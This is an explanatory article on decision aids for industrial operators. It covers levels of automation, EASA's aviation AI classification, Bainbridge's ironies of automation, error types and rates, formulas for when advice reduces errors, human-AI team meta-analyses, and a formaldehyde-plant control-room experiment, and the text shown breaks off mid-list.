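# Augmented intelligence for industrial operators: the evidence on human error in safety-critical work

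## What is augmented intelligence, and which industrial decisions does it support?

Augmented intelligence is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide, unlike software that decides and acts by itself. In industry, that person is an operator, such as someone in the control room of a refinery or power station, a pilot, an air traffic controller, an inspector looking for cracks in a turbine blade, or a technician diagnosing a vibrating pump. The software, called a decision aid, may only sort alarms, or it may name a fault and recommend a response. One common reason companies install decision aids is the hope of reducing human error, which means an action or omission that departs from what the task required, whether or not harm follows.

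### The decisions operators make

A control-room operator supervises a process mostly through screens. Sensors report temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. The control system automatically holds most of these at their set values and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. On a quiet shift the operator may adjust very little. When something fails, the operator suddenly has to notice that the plant has left its normal state, find the cause, choose an action (often from written procedures), carry it out, and check that the plant responds. A single fault can set off dozens of alarms because its effects spread. For example, a failed pump can upset a flow, then a level, then a temperature downstream. The operator has to tell the cause from its consequences.

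Pilots make similar decisions, with fewer people and often less time. When an engine warning appears, two pilots have to work out whether the engine or the sensor is at fault, and then whether to continue, divert or shut the engine down. Air traffic controllers mostly decide ahead of events, judging whether two aircraft will pass too close in a few minutes and which of them should turn or change altitude.

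Maintenance work is slower, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed for weeks. An inspector decides whether a mark on a part is a crack and whether it is large enough to reject the part. A technician decides which component is causing a symptom, and a wrong diagnosis means replacing a healthy part and leaving the faulty one in place. A planner decides how long a worn machine can keep running, since stopping it too early loses production unnecessarily and stopping it too late means it may fail in service.

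### Who holds the decision

The same kind of algorithm can be used for augmented or artificial intelligence. For example, a model that diagnoses faults in the feed line of a chemical reactor might read flow, pressure and temperature every second, compare the pattern with those of known faults, and give each fault a probability. It might find a 93% probability that the feed valve has stuck open, a fault remedied by closing an isolation valve further up the line.

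In augmented intelligence, a model advises an operator, who decides whether to act. In a plant that uses it, the screen displays the model's diagnosis, the readings behind it and the recommended remedy, and the isolation valve stays open until the operator closes it. The operator may first check the reactor level or send someone to look at the valve, and may decide that the model is wrong. A second plant that uses the same model to close the valve automatically, whenever the probability of the diagnosis passes 90%, is not using augmented intelligence.

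A third plant might give the operator thirty seconds to cancel before the valve closes. The operator can veto the closure, but if they are on the telephone and do nothing, the valve closes, whereas in the first plant it would stay open. Much of the equipment that manufacturers describe as keeping a human in charge belongs somewhere in this middle ground, so it is worth asking of any product what happens when the operator does nothing.

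### Where the idea came from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a division of labour that computers could not yet support. People would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work that prepares a decision. He based the argument partly on a log of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one. He also pointed to a working example, the American air-defence system SAGE, whose computers already suggested courses of action to their operators. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever, because he thought machines might eventually outdo people at most mental work. He thought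 the interim could last 10 years or 500.

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the idea its lasting name, augmentation. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. In his example, an architect working at a screen lays out a building on a hillside, and a computer "clerk" works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart also insisted on improving the whole system of a trained person, their tools, their language and their methods. On that view, two plants could buy the same decision aid and get different results because they trained their operators differently.

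Licklider and Engelbart wrote about better and faster thinking, largely in scientific, technical and professional work. The claim that advice from a computer will also reduce an operator's mistakes during an emergency needs separate evidence.

### Stages and levels of automation

"Who decides?" is too coarse a question for engineering, since a decision has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The model divides a task into four stages, which follow a simple account of how people process information:

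- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data;
- analysing it, which covers drawing inferences and making predictions;
- choosing among possible actions;
- acting.

Software can take over each stage to a low or high degree, independently of the others. For choosing and acting, the model uses a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 2 it lists every option, at level 3 it narrows the list, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 it does so only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without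 involving anyone. The reactor model above was at level 4 in the plant that displayed its advice, level 6 in the plant with the thirty-second veto, and level 7 or higher in the plant where it closed the valve directly.

Five common industrial systems fall on the scheme as follows.

| System | What the software does | Stage | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter | Ranks alarms and hides or dims the minor ones | Acquiring information | Finding the cause, choosing, acting |
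| Fault diagnosis | Combines readings into a probable cause | Analysing | Judging the diagnosis, choosing, acting |
| Remaining-life estimate for a pump | Projects bearing wear forward to a likely failure date | Analysing (prediction) | Deciding when to stop the pump |
| Recommended procedure | Picks out one course of action | Choosing, level 4 | Accepting or rejecting it, acting |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops the plant when a reading crosses a limit | All four, ending in action at level 7 or above | Finding out what happened, restarting |

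The automatic shutdown is often the simplest of the five devices. It may consist of only a few sensors and a relay, but it has more authority than the most sophisticated diagnostic model. The alarm filter can influence decisions even though it leaves every choice to the operator, because an operator cannot weigh an alarm that the filter has hidden. Small changes in wording can also move a system along the scheme, from analysis ("About 40 days of bearing life left") to recommendation ("Replace the bearing by Friday"). The recommendation includes a judgement about acceptable risk that somebody made when writing the software.

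Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers who use the model to judge each arrangement by how it affects people's mental workload, their knowledge of the system's state, their complacency and their skills. They write in the abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Researchers dispute whether the model predicts those changes in real plants. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions have failed to match real-life observations. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. The model is therefore safer to use for describing what a decision aid does than for predicting how many errors its users will make.

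### An official version: Europe's aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned the vocabulary into a classification. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning bases the levels on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, and adds a column for the authority of the "end user", meaning the pilot, controller or technician. A summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026) puts a Level 0 below these levels.

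| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Does not arise |
| 1A | Supports the user in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user in choosing | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, under the user's supervision | Partial |
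| 3A | Decides and acts automatically; the user can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts automatically, with no user involved | None |

The 2024 guidance gives examples for most of the boundaries. A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or amend is at Level 1B. One that proceeds with an automatic landing, while the pilot can still break off and go around, is at Level 2A. A "virtual co-pilot" that divides tasks with a single human pilot and renegotiates the division in flight is at Level 2B. A system is at Level 3A if a person monitors a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert sounds.

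Level 1 is augmented intelligence as defined above. Level 2A fits the definition only in part. It includes a system that sets up the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land, where the human plainly makes the decision. It also includes the automatic landing that continues unless the pilot intervenes. EASA credits the user with full authority in both cases, reasoning that the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. This describes what the design permits and doesn't establish how often a tired pilot cross-checks.

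The agency also tries to stop applicants from classifying their products too low. A system with several functions is classified at the level of its highest-level function, even if the crew uses only the simpler ones. An applicant in doubt must assume the higher level. Human oversight does not excuse weak engineering either. The 2024 guidance excluded machine-learning components from the two most critical classes of airborne equipment, whatever the pilot's role.

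None of this is binding law yet. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the scheme to Level 3, including operations with no human present. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025, closed the public comment period in March, and had not yet responded to the comments in September. That proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. A second will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

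Developers are building both tools that assist people and systems that act automatically. At a conference on AI, the Lufthansa Group told EASA about a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model, and Boeing described a system that taxis an aircraft automatically. FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of the ten finalists in a competition the agency held in September 2026. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and see where the uncertainty lies. Ryan quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That description places the product at Level 1, but it gives no information about whether crews make fewer errors with it.

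### The case for keeping a person, and the case against

The main argument for augmentation is that people can respond to events nobody planned for. Designers can automate responses only to situations they have thought of, and a large plant can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. Licklider argued in 1960 that each rare event is improbable, but the sum of their probabilities "is often much too large to neglect", and that handling them was one of the operator's most important functions. A person can notice that a reading makes no physical sense, smell smoke, or telephone someone who installed the valve. The other argument is that when a named person decides, that person can explain the decision and be held accountable for it. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, accountability is unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, but Level 3 will need special consideration because authority passes to the machine.

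Pilots' organisations hold this position firmly. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (December 2025), from the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), accepts that AI can strengthen decision-making, data analysis and safety oversight. But it holds that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that humans must keep full control and accountability in all operations. The ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* bases this position on the pilot's role as an independent decision-maker when conditions are unpredictable. An information paper for the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2025) adds that nobody has shown designs that replace pilot input with an algorithm to be safer than two well-trained, well-rested pilots.

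These associations represent people whose jobs are at stake, so their argument should be examined closely, though not dismissed. Their point about the burden of proof seems sound, but it also applies to their own position. "AI must support pilots" is itself a claim about safety, and an advisory system needs evidence just as an autonomous one does.

One argument for more automation is speed. Some faults develop faster than a person can read a screen, which is why plants have had automatic shutdowns for decades and few operators would want to give them up. Another is consistency. A machine responds to the same readings in the same way at any hour, and it does not get bored, skip a checklist step or forget to reopen a valve after maintenance. However, it is equally consistent in its mistakes, and one flaw in the software can affect every site that runs it. EASA accepts part of the argument for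 automation, stating that some AI applications bring a safety benefit that conventional methods could not achieve. Some planned operations may also have no operator on the spot to advise. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong expects air taxis to be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot on board who makes or supervises every operational decision.

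### The ironies of automation

The best-known objection to the case for automation is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify, so the operator they distrust is left with the tasks they found too hard to automate. Licklider had described the same outcome in 1960, in "semi-automatic" systems that began as attempts at full automation and fell short.

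People in such a plant still have two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and they are badly placed to do either. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires practised skills and up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state, and operators get both from running the plant themselves, which the automation has stopped them doing. The process is also probably behaving oddly by the time its controller can no longer handle it. Operators must also judge whether the controller is doing its job properly, even though engineers installed it because it does that job better than the operators. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the largest spending on training, because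 their operators get no practice in their ordinary work.

The argument is about where errors will occur and leaves open how many there will be. If automation removes a hundred routine slips a year but operators then mishandle one rare failure, the plant may be better or worse off, depending on how serious the slips and the failure are. Still, later researchers have repeatedly raised the underlying concern. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors is a questionable design choice, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

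Augmented intelligence only advises, so the operator still makes the decisions. This should keep the operator in practice and aware of what the plant is doing, but it does not guarantee independent judgement. An operator who receives a diagnosis at the start of every fault may stop forming one, for reasons such as time pressure or a long run of correct advice. The job then becomes checking a computer's conclusions, which is the monitoring role that Bainbridge described, except that the operator is accountable for the decision.

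Whether an operator reduces wrong actions depends partly on how often they accept the model's wrong diagnoses. In an invented example, a diagnostic model is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, so it causes 5 wrong actions if it controls the valves directly. An operator who accepts 40% of the wrong diagnoses and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones reduces the total to 3.9, with 2 from accepting bad advice and 1.9 from rejecting good advice. If the operator accepts 80% of the wrong diagnoses instead, the total rises to 5.9, which is more than without an operator.

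If the model is wrong in a share *w* of cases, and the operator accepts a share *a* of the wrong advice and rejects a share *r* of the right advice, the error rate is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r*. The operator improves on the model alone only when *w*(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 − *w*)*r*. This is harder with a more accurate model. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases, a careful operator who accepts only 40% of the wrong advice and rejects about 2% of the right advice produces about 2.4 wrong actions, compared with 1 for the model alone. The formula can understate the operator's errors because it assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then does the right thing. It can also undervalue the operator because it counts all errors equally, and catching one wrong diagnosis that would have wrecked the reactor may be worth many needless refusals.

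In recent guidance, EASA states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role a design gives its user is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For AI tools in approved aviation organisations, such as maintenance companies, EASA proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should have to qualify to a standard that matches the risk.

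## How can a change in human error be measured?

Finding out whether a decision aid reduces human error requires counting the errors operators make with it and without it. This is difficult because most errors do no harm, so nobody records them. Operators also make several kinds of error, and a decision aid can prevent only some of them.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

British safety guidance follows a classification by the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), he sorts errors by whether the action went as intended and, if it did, whether the plan was good enough to reach its goal. He puts rule-breaking in a separate category.

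- A slip is an action that does not go as planned. In an example from the Energy Institute's *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), an operator means to close circuit breaker A and closes B, which is identical and next to it.
- A lapse is a failure of memory or attention. An operator switches a level controller to manual, takes a telephone call and forgets to switch it back.
- A mistake is a wrong plan that the person carries out as intended. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, describes one in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*. An operator expected a tank to take about 30 minutes to fill, did not know that the inlet pipe was now wider, and ignored the high-level alarms because the tank "could not" be full yet. It overflowed.
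- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. After a week of false alarms from one sensor, an operator silences the next alarm without making the check that the procedure requires.

Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. The tank operator made a rule-based mistake, because he relied on a rule of thumb about filling times that had worked until the pipe changed. A knowledge-based mistake happens when no rule fits a new situation and the operator has to reason it out, as with a combination of faults that the procedures do not cover.

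A decision aid that diagnoses faults mainly addresses mistakes. It will not prevent slips such as accidentally switching the wrong breaker. Operators may also make a new rule-based mistake by applying a usually sound rule, "do what the screen recommends", when the recommendation is wrong. Reporting only the total number of errors could therefore hide a fall in misdiagnoses if most errors are slips, or hide new mistakes if the total falls. Errors cannot always be sorted by type, though, and HSE warns that some fit more than one category.

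Sources also disagree about whether an error must cause harm to count. HSE's guidance defines something as a human error only if it led to an undesirable outcome. Reason holds that the vast majority of errors have no consequences, and that circumstances largely decide which ones do. The same kind of slip can switch on a kettle instead of a toaster or help to destroy a reactor. Reason's view is more useful for judging a decision aid, because an operator's misdiagnosis of a fault is evidence about the aid even if no harm follows. HSE's definition would exclude that case from the count.

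### Estimating an error rate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Accident statistics usually supply only the first number. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, for example, relates 41 of 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 to human failure. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many times operators did the same jobs without an accident.

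Some nuclear plants have recorded both errors and the opportunities for them. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites error rates from maintenance work in German plants. Staff failed once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, once in 33 when connecting a test cable to a control cabinet, and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies. The last rate is 70 times the first, so a plant-wide average would mean little. Xing and colleagues write that investigators would ideally count errors and opportunities repeatedly in the same conditions, for many types of staff and task, but that "such ideal data do not exist".

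When errors are too rare or too poorly recorded to count, engineers estimate their probability with human reliability analysis. The analyst breaks a job into tasks, gives each a base error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as fatigue or a bad display. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) describes an early method, THERP, that treats each step as a success or a failure and takes the adjustments from tables. There are now about fifty methods.

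In the NRC's general method, an adverse condition has a weight *w*, equal to the error rate in that condition divided by the rate without it. Unless there is evidence that conditions interact, the calculation is:

*P* = base probability × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …]

Suppose a task has a base error probability of 1%, the display triples errors and fatigue doubles them. Adding the two increases to the base gives 1% × (1 + 2 + 1), or 4%. Most other methods multiply the weights, which would give 6%. Xing and colleagues found that addition fitted a limited set of experiments better, but they doubt that one rule suits every combination of factors. The analyst then includes the chance that the operator does the right thing too late. If that chance is 5%, the total error probability is 1 − (0.96 × 0.95), or about 8.8%.

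*TEAM-SimHRA* criticises the standard methods for using fixed multipliers even though workload and time pressure change and interact during an event, and for modelling one operator where a control room has a crew. Another common fault, according to HSE, is giving precise, usually very low, probabilities of human failure with no documented assumptions or data behind them. This matters for decision aids because an analyst can lower a predicted error probability simply by assuming that a new aid improves the operator's information. The lower figure should count as evidence of improvement only if it is based on errors observed with a similar aid.

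### Speed, workload and situation awareness

Because errors are hard to count, researchers often measure something they expect to correlate with them. Reaction time is the easiest to measure, since a simulator can log the seconds between an alarm and the operator's response. But an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it will respond faster even when the advice is wrong. Faster responses also prevent errors mainly when time is short. If operators have ten minutes to respond to a reactor alarm and reliably need three, cutting their response time to two will prevent almost no errors.

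Researchers usually measure workload, the mental demand of a task, with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers combine the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. In the original version, operators also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most. The score falls both when an aid takes over a tedious search through trend displays and when the operator stops checking, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone which has happened. Workload can also rise while errors fall, because comparing a diagnosis with the raw readings is extra work.

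Situation awareness means knowing the state of the plant or aircraft, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the full version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves by answering ten questions on a scale of 1 to 7. The questions cover the demands of the situation (*D*), the attention they had available (*S*, for supply) and their understanding (*U*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). An operator with *U* = 15, *D* = 15 and *S* = 18 scores 18. If an aid makes the situation feel less demanding and *D* drops to 10, the score rises to 23, even though the operator understands no more. A more basic weakness of self-rating is that people don't know what they have missed.

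The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests what operators know. While the simulated plant keeps running and the displays stay visible, a researcher signals that a question is waiting. When the operator accepts it, the researcher asks something like "Is the level in tank 2 rising or falling?" A quick correct answer suggests that the operator knew the answer or where to look. Researchers treat the delay before accepting as a sign of workload.

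SPAM, which times operators' answers to questions about the current situation, is less prone to bias than SART, which relies on self-ratings, but it still does not count errors. An aid that shows the tank level beside its diagnosis will speed up answers about that level even when the diagnosis is wrong, and an operator can know every reading and still misjudge the cause. A question may also draw attention to a reading the operator would otherwise have overlooked, which changes the behaviour under study. These measures are more useful for explaining a change in errors than for showing that there was one.

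### The error rate with a decision aid

A decision aid can reduce errors when it is right and add to them when it is wrong. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the advice is right (in the earlier formula for a diagnostic model, the same letter stood for rejected advice). Let *e*₁ be the operator's error rate when the advice is right, and *e*₂ the rate when it is wrong. The overall error rate is:

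*e* = *r*·*e*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*e*₂

This is the same as *e*₂ − *r*(*e*₂ − *e*₁). If *e*₀ is the operators' error rate without the aid, the aid helps only when *e* is below *e*₀, which means that *r*(*e*₂ − *e*₁) must be greater than *e*₂ − *e*₀. Operators normally do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, so *e*₂ − *e*₁ is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

*r* > (*e*₂ − *e*₀) / (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

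In a hypothetical case, operators misdiagnose 20% of faults on their own, 5% when an aid is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the aid is right less than 40/55 of the time, or about 73%, operators make more errors with it than without it.

Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 faults, operators working alone would misdiagnose 200. With the aid, they would misdiagnose 45 of the 900 faults where its advice is right and 60 of the 100 where its advice is wrong. The error rate would fall from 20% to 10.5%. If they made those 60 errors by accepting the aid's diagnosis, 57% of the remaining errors would come from following wrong advice.

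The threshold depends heavily on *e*₂. If training cut *e*₂ from 60% to 30%, the aid would need to be right only 40% of the time. Experimenters often have to make an aid wrong more often than a real one would be to see how people react. If the advice were right half the time, the operators in the example would have an error rate of 32.5%, and the aid would look harmful. Experimenters therefore need to report *e*₁ and *e*₂ separately, so that a plant can put its own *r* into the formula. This assumes operators treat a 90% reliable aid as they would a 50% reliable one, and they may well check the more reliable aid less.

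The aid may not have caused all 60 errors, because software often fails on the same difficult faults that people do. If the operators would have misdiagnosed 50 of those 100 faults unaided, the aid added only 10 errors on them. Estimating the unaided number requires a comparison group of operators who diagnose the same faults without advice.

Like the formula for the reactor model, this one counts all errors equally. They can be weighted by counting an ordinary error as 1 unit of harm and an error from following wrong advice as *h* units. The 1,000 faults then lead to 200 units of harm without the aid and 45 + 60*h* with it. The aid does more harm than good once *h* is above about 2.6, even though it nearly halves the number of errors. A value that high is plausible if the aid tends to fail on rare, dangerous faults that its developers had little data on. Conversely, an aid that catches the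 few worst faults could be worth having even if the number of errors stays the same.

### Why small studies miss rare errors

Researchers commonly design a study to have 80% power at 5% significance. This means that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect where there is none. If two separate groups make one decision each, with true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

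*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The formula gives 73 people per group for a fall from 20% to 5%, and a slightly more exact version gives about 75. Detecting a halving of a 10% rate requires about 435 people per group. For a 1% rate, it requires about 4,700, because the difference between the two rates, which is in the denominator, is so small. Readers can use these figures to judge group sizes in experiments such as the formaldehyde-plant study in the next section.

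Many decisions from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because some people are consistently more careful than others. If a study needs 4,700 independent decisions per group and each person makes 20, it needs 235 people per group when those decisions are independent, but about 680 when the correlation between one person's decisions is only 0.1. A small study that records no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. After 30 error-free trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

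Researchers can make the scenarios harder so that more people fail, but then the results apply only to hard scenarios. Companies can count events that are more common than accidents. Airlines, for example, already scan flight recordings for what Reason calls exceedances, such as approaches flown too fast. There are plenty of these, but he points out that they are not necessarily errors and that the records contain little about why they happened.

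### The person alone, the aid alone, and both

In the invented case, the aid alone is wrong 10% of the time, slightly less often than operators using it (10.5%). As can happen with the reactor model, the operators go wrong on enough correctly diagnosed faults to cancel out the wrong diagnoses they catch. A study that compared only operators with and without the aid would show only that errors had nearly halved. A full test needs results for the person alone, the aid alone and the two together.

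*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main benchmark. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI. The paper measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was a little larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as operators do in much of their work.

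The combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were wrong 45% of the time, the AI alone 27%, and people with the AI 31%. In classifying pictures of birds, the error rates were 19%, 27% and 10%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. If so, an aid may work best with operators who are already good at the task, though this is a hypothesis about a pattern across studies.

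*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, they found no average loss or gain. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

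For industrial operators, this is indirect evidence. The update leaves out rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models, so a conventional alarm filter would not qualify. It also counts both shorter completion times and lower error rates as better performance, so 0.53 is not a measured reduction in errors.

Individual studies do find human-AI teams that outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who received advice from a large language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the "human-only" and "AI-only" results. However, the "human-only" participants already had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, so the experiment measured what a language model adds to an existing aid. That comparison may suit a plant that is thinking of replacing its current aid, but it does not show how people would perform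 unaided.

A more general objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the software. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did worse (−0.17), but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

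No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Industrial operators have months or years to learn how an aid behaves, which is a reason to expect them to do better than a volunteer in a half-hour session. But their feedback is often late, as in maintenance, or missing. For example, an air traffic controller who turns an aircraft in response to an aid's warning never learns whether it would have come too close to another.

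## Do decision aids reduce errors in chemical plant control rooms?

The fullest experiment on this question comes from the EU-funded project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC). Researchers from the Politecnico di Torino, the Technological University Dublin and their partners simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and asked 92 people to deal with three faults. Some people had a plain list of alarms and a paper manual, and others also had software that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. The software made people much faster but did not measurably reduce the number who failed. Only a far simpler aid, which coloured the alarms by importance, significantly reduced failures.

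Two of the three faults affect the methanol storage tank. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure drops. Air can then enter the tank and form a flammable mixture, and in the worst case the tank collapses inwards.

### How the decision aid works

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, which detects a fault, chooses an action, refines the setting and displays its advice.

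To detect a fault, it looks for readings that do not fit together. It holds a probability for each reading separately and for all of them at once, and calculates a measure of conflict:

conf = log [ *P*(reading 1) × *P*(reading 2) × … / *P*(all the readings together) ]

A positive result means that the combination of readings is less likely than it would be if the readings were unrelated. In scenario 1, the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode, which normally gives a flow of about 4 m³/h, but the measured flow is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the valve is in automatic mode 95% of the time, the flow is low 5% of the time, and the two coincide 0.5% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 4.75% of the time (95% × 5%), which is 9.5 times as often. The result is the natural logarithm of 9.5, or about 2.25, and the software flags a conflict.

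The software then adds a possible fault to the readings and repeats the calculation. Suppose the valve's controller is faulty 1% of the time, and this fault is present in 90% of cases where the flow is low in automatic mode. The measure then falls to about −2.25. A negative value means the fault would explain the readings, so the software reports a control valve failure.

To choose an action, the software uses a dynamic influence diagram. An influence diagram is a network of linked quantities, such as flows, pressures and possible accidents, with probabilities for how each affects the next. It also contains the decisions open to the operator and a value, or utility, for each outcome. The diagram is dynamic because it repeats the network for successive moments, in this case ten steps of one minute, so that it forecasts the next ten minutes. The developers took most of the probabilities for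 the tank from physical equations, such as the gas law that gives the pressure from the amount of nitrogen and the space it fills. The expected utility of an action *a* is:

*EU*(*a*) = *P*(*h*₁) × *U*(*a*, *h*₁) + *P*(*h*₂) × *U*(*a*, *h*₂) + …

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and their probabilities depend on the readings and the action. The software recommends the action with the highest total. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. If leaving the valve in automatic mode carried a 10% chance of a $1 million accident, and manual control a 1% chance, the expected losses would be $100,000 and $10,000, so the software would recommend manual control. In scenario 1, it recommended switching the valve to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h.

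The diagram gives a range because it divides every quantity into intervals, and finer intervals would make it too slow to compute. A second program, a reinforcement-learning agent, supplies an exact figure. The agent learned by trial and error on the process, receiving a higher reward the closer the readings stayed to their targets. In scenario 1 it proposed 5.6 m³/h. The software shows the agent's figure only if it lies inside the diagram's range, so if the agent had proposed 8, the operator would have seen only "4 to 7". This check guards against a strange number from a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but not against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines the range.

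The aid shows the operator the fault, its likely consequences and a list of steps. The operator clicks a button to acknowledge the advice, then moves the controls by hand. The aid is at level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation because nothing changes in the plant until the operator acts. The list is shorter than the written procedure for the same alarm because it leaves out the troubleshooting.

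The developers prepared this software for the faults in the experiment. For the third scenario, they judged a model of the whole process infeasible and built a smaller one for that fault alone. A real plant also has faults that nobody has modelled, and the experiment did not test the software on those. Two of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software runs the influence diagram.

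### Four groups and three faults

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers equally into four groups, each with one more aid than the last. The volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and the rest included PhD candidates and some professors.

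| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, everyone faced the same three scenarios, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes, in the same order.

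- In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control fails and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and to slow the pump in the meantime.
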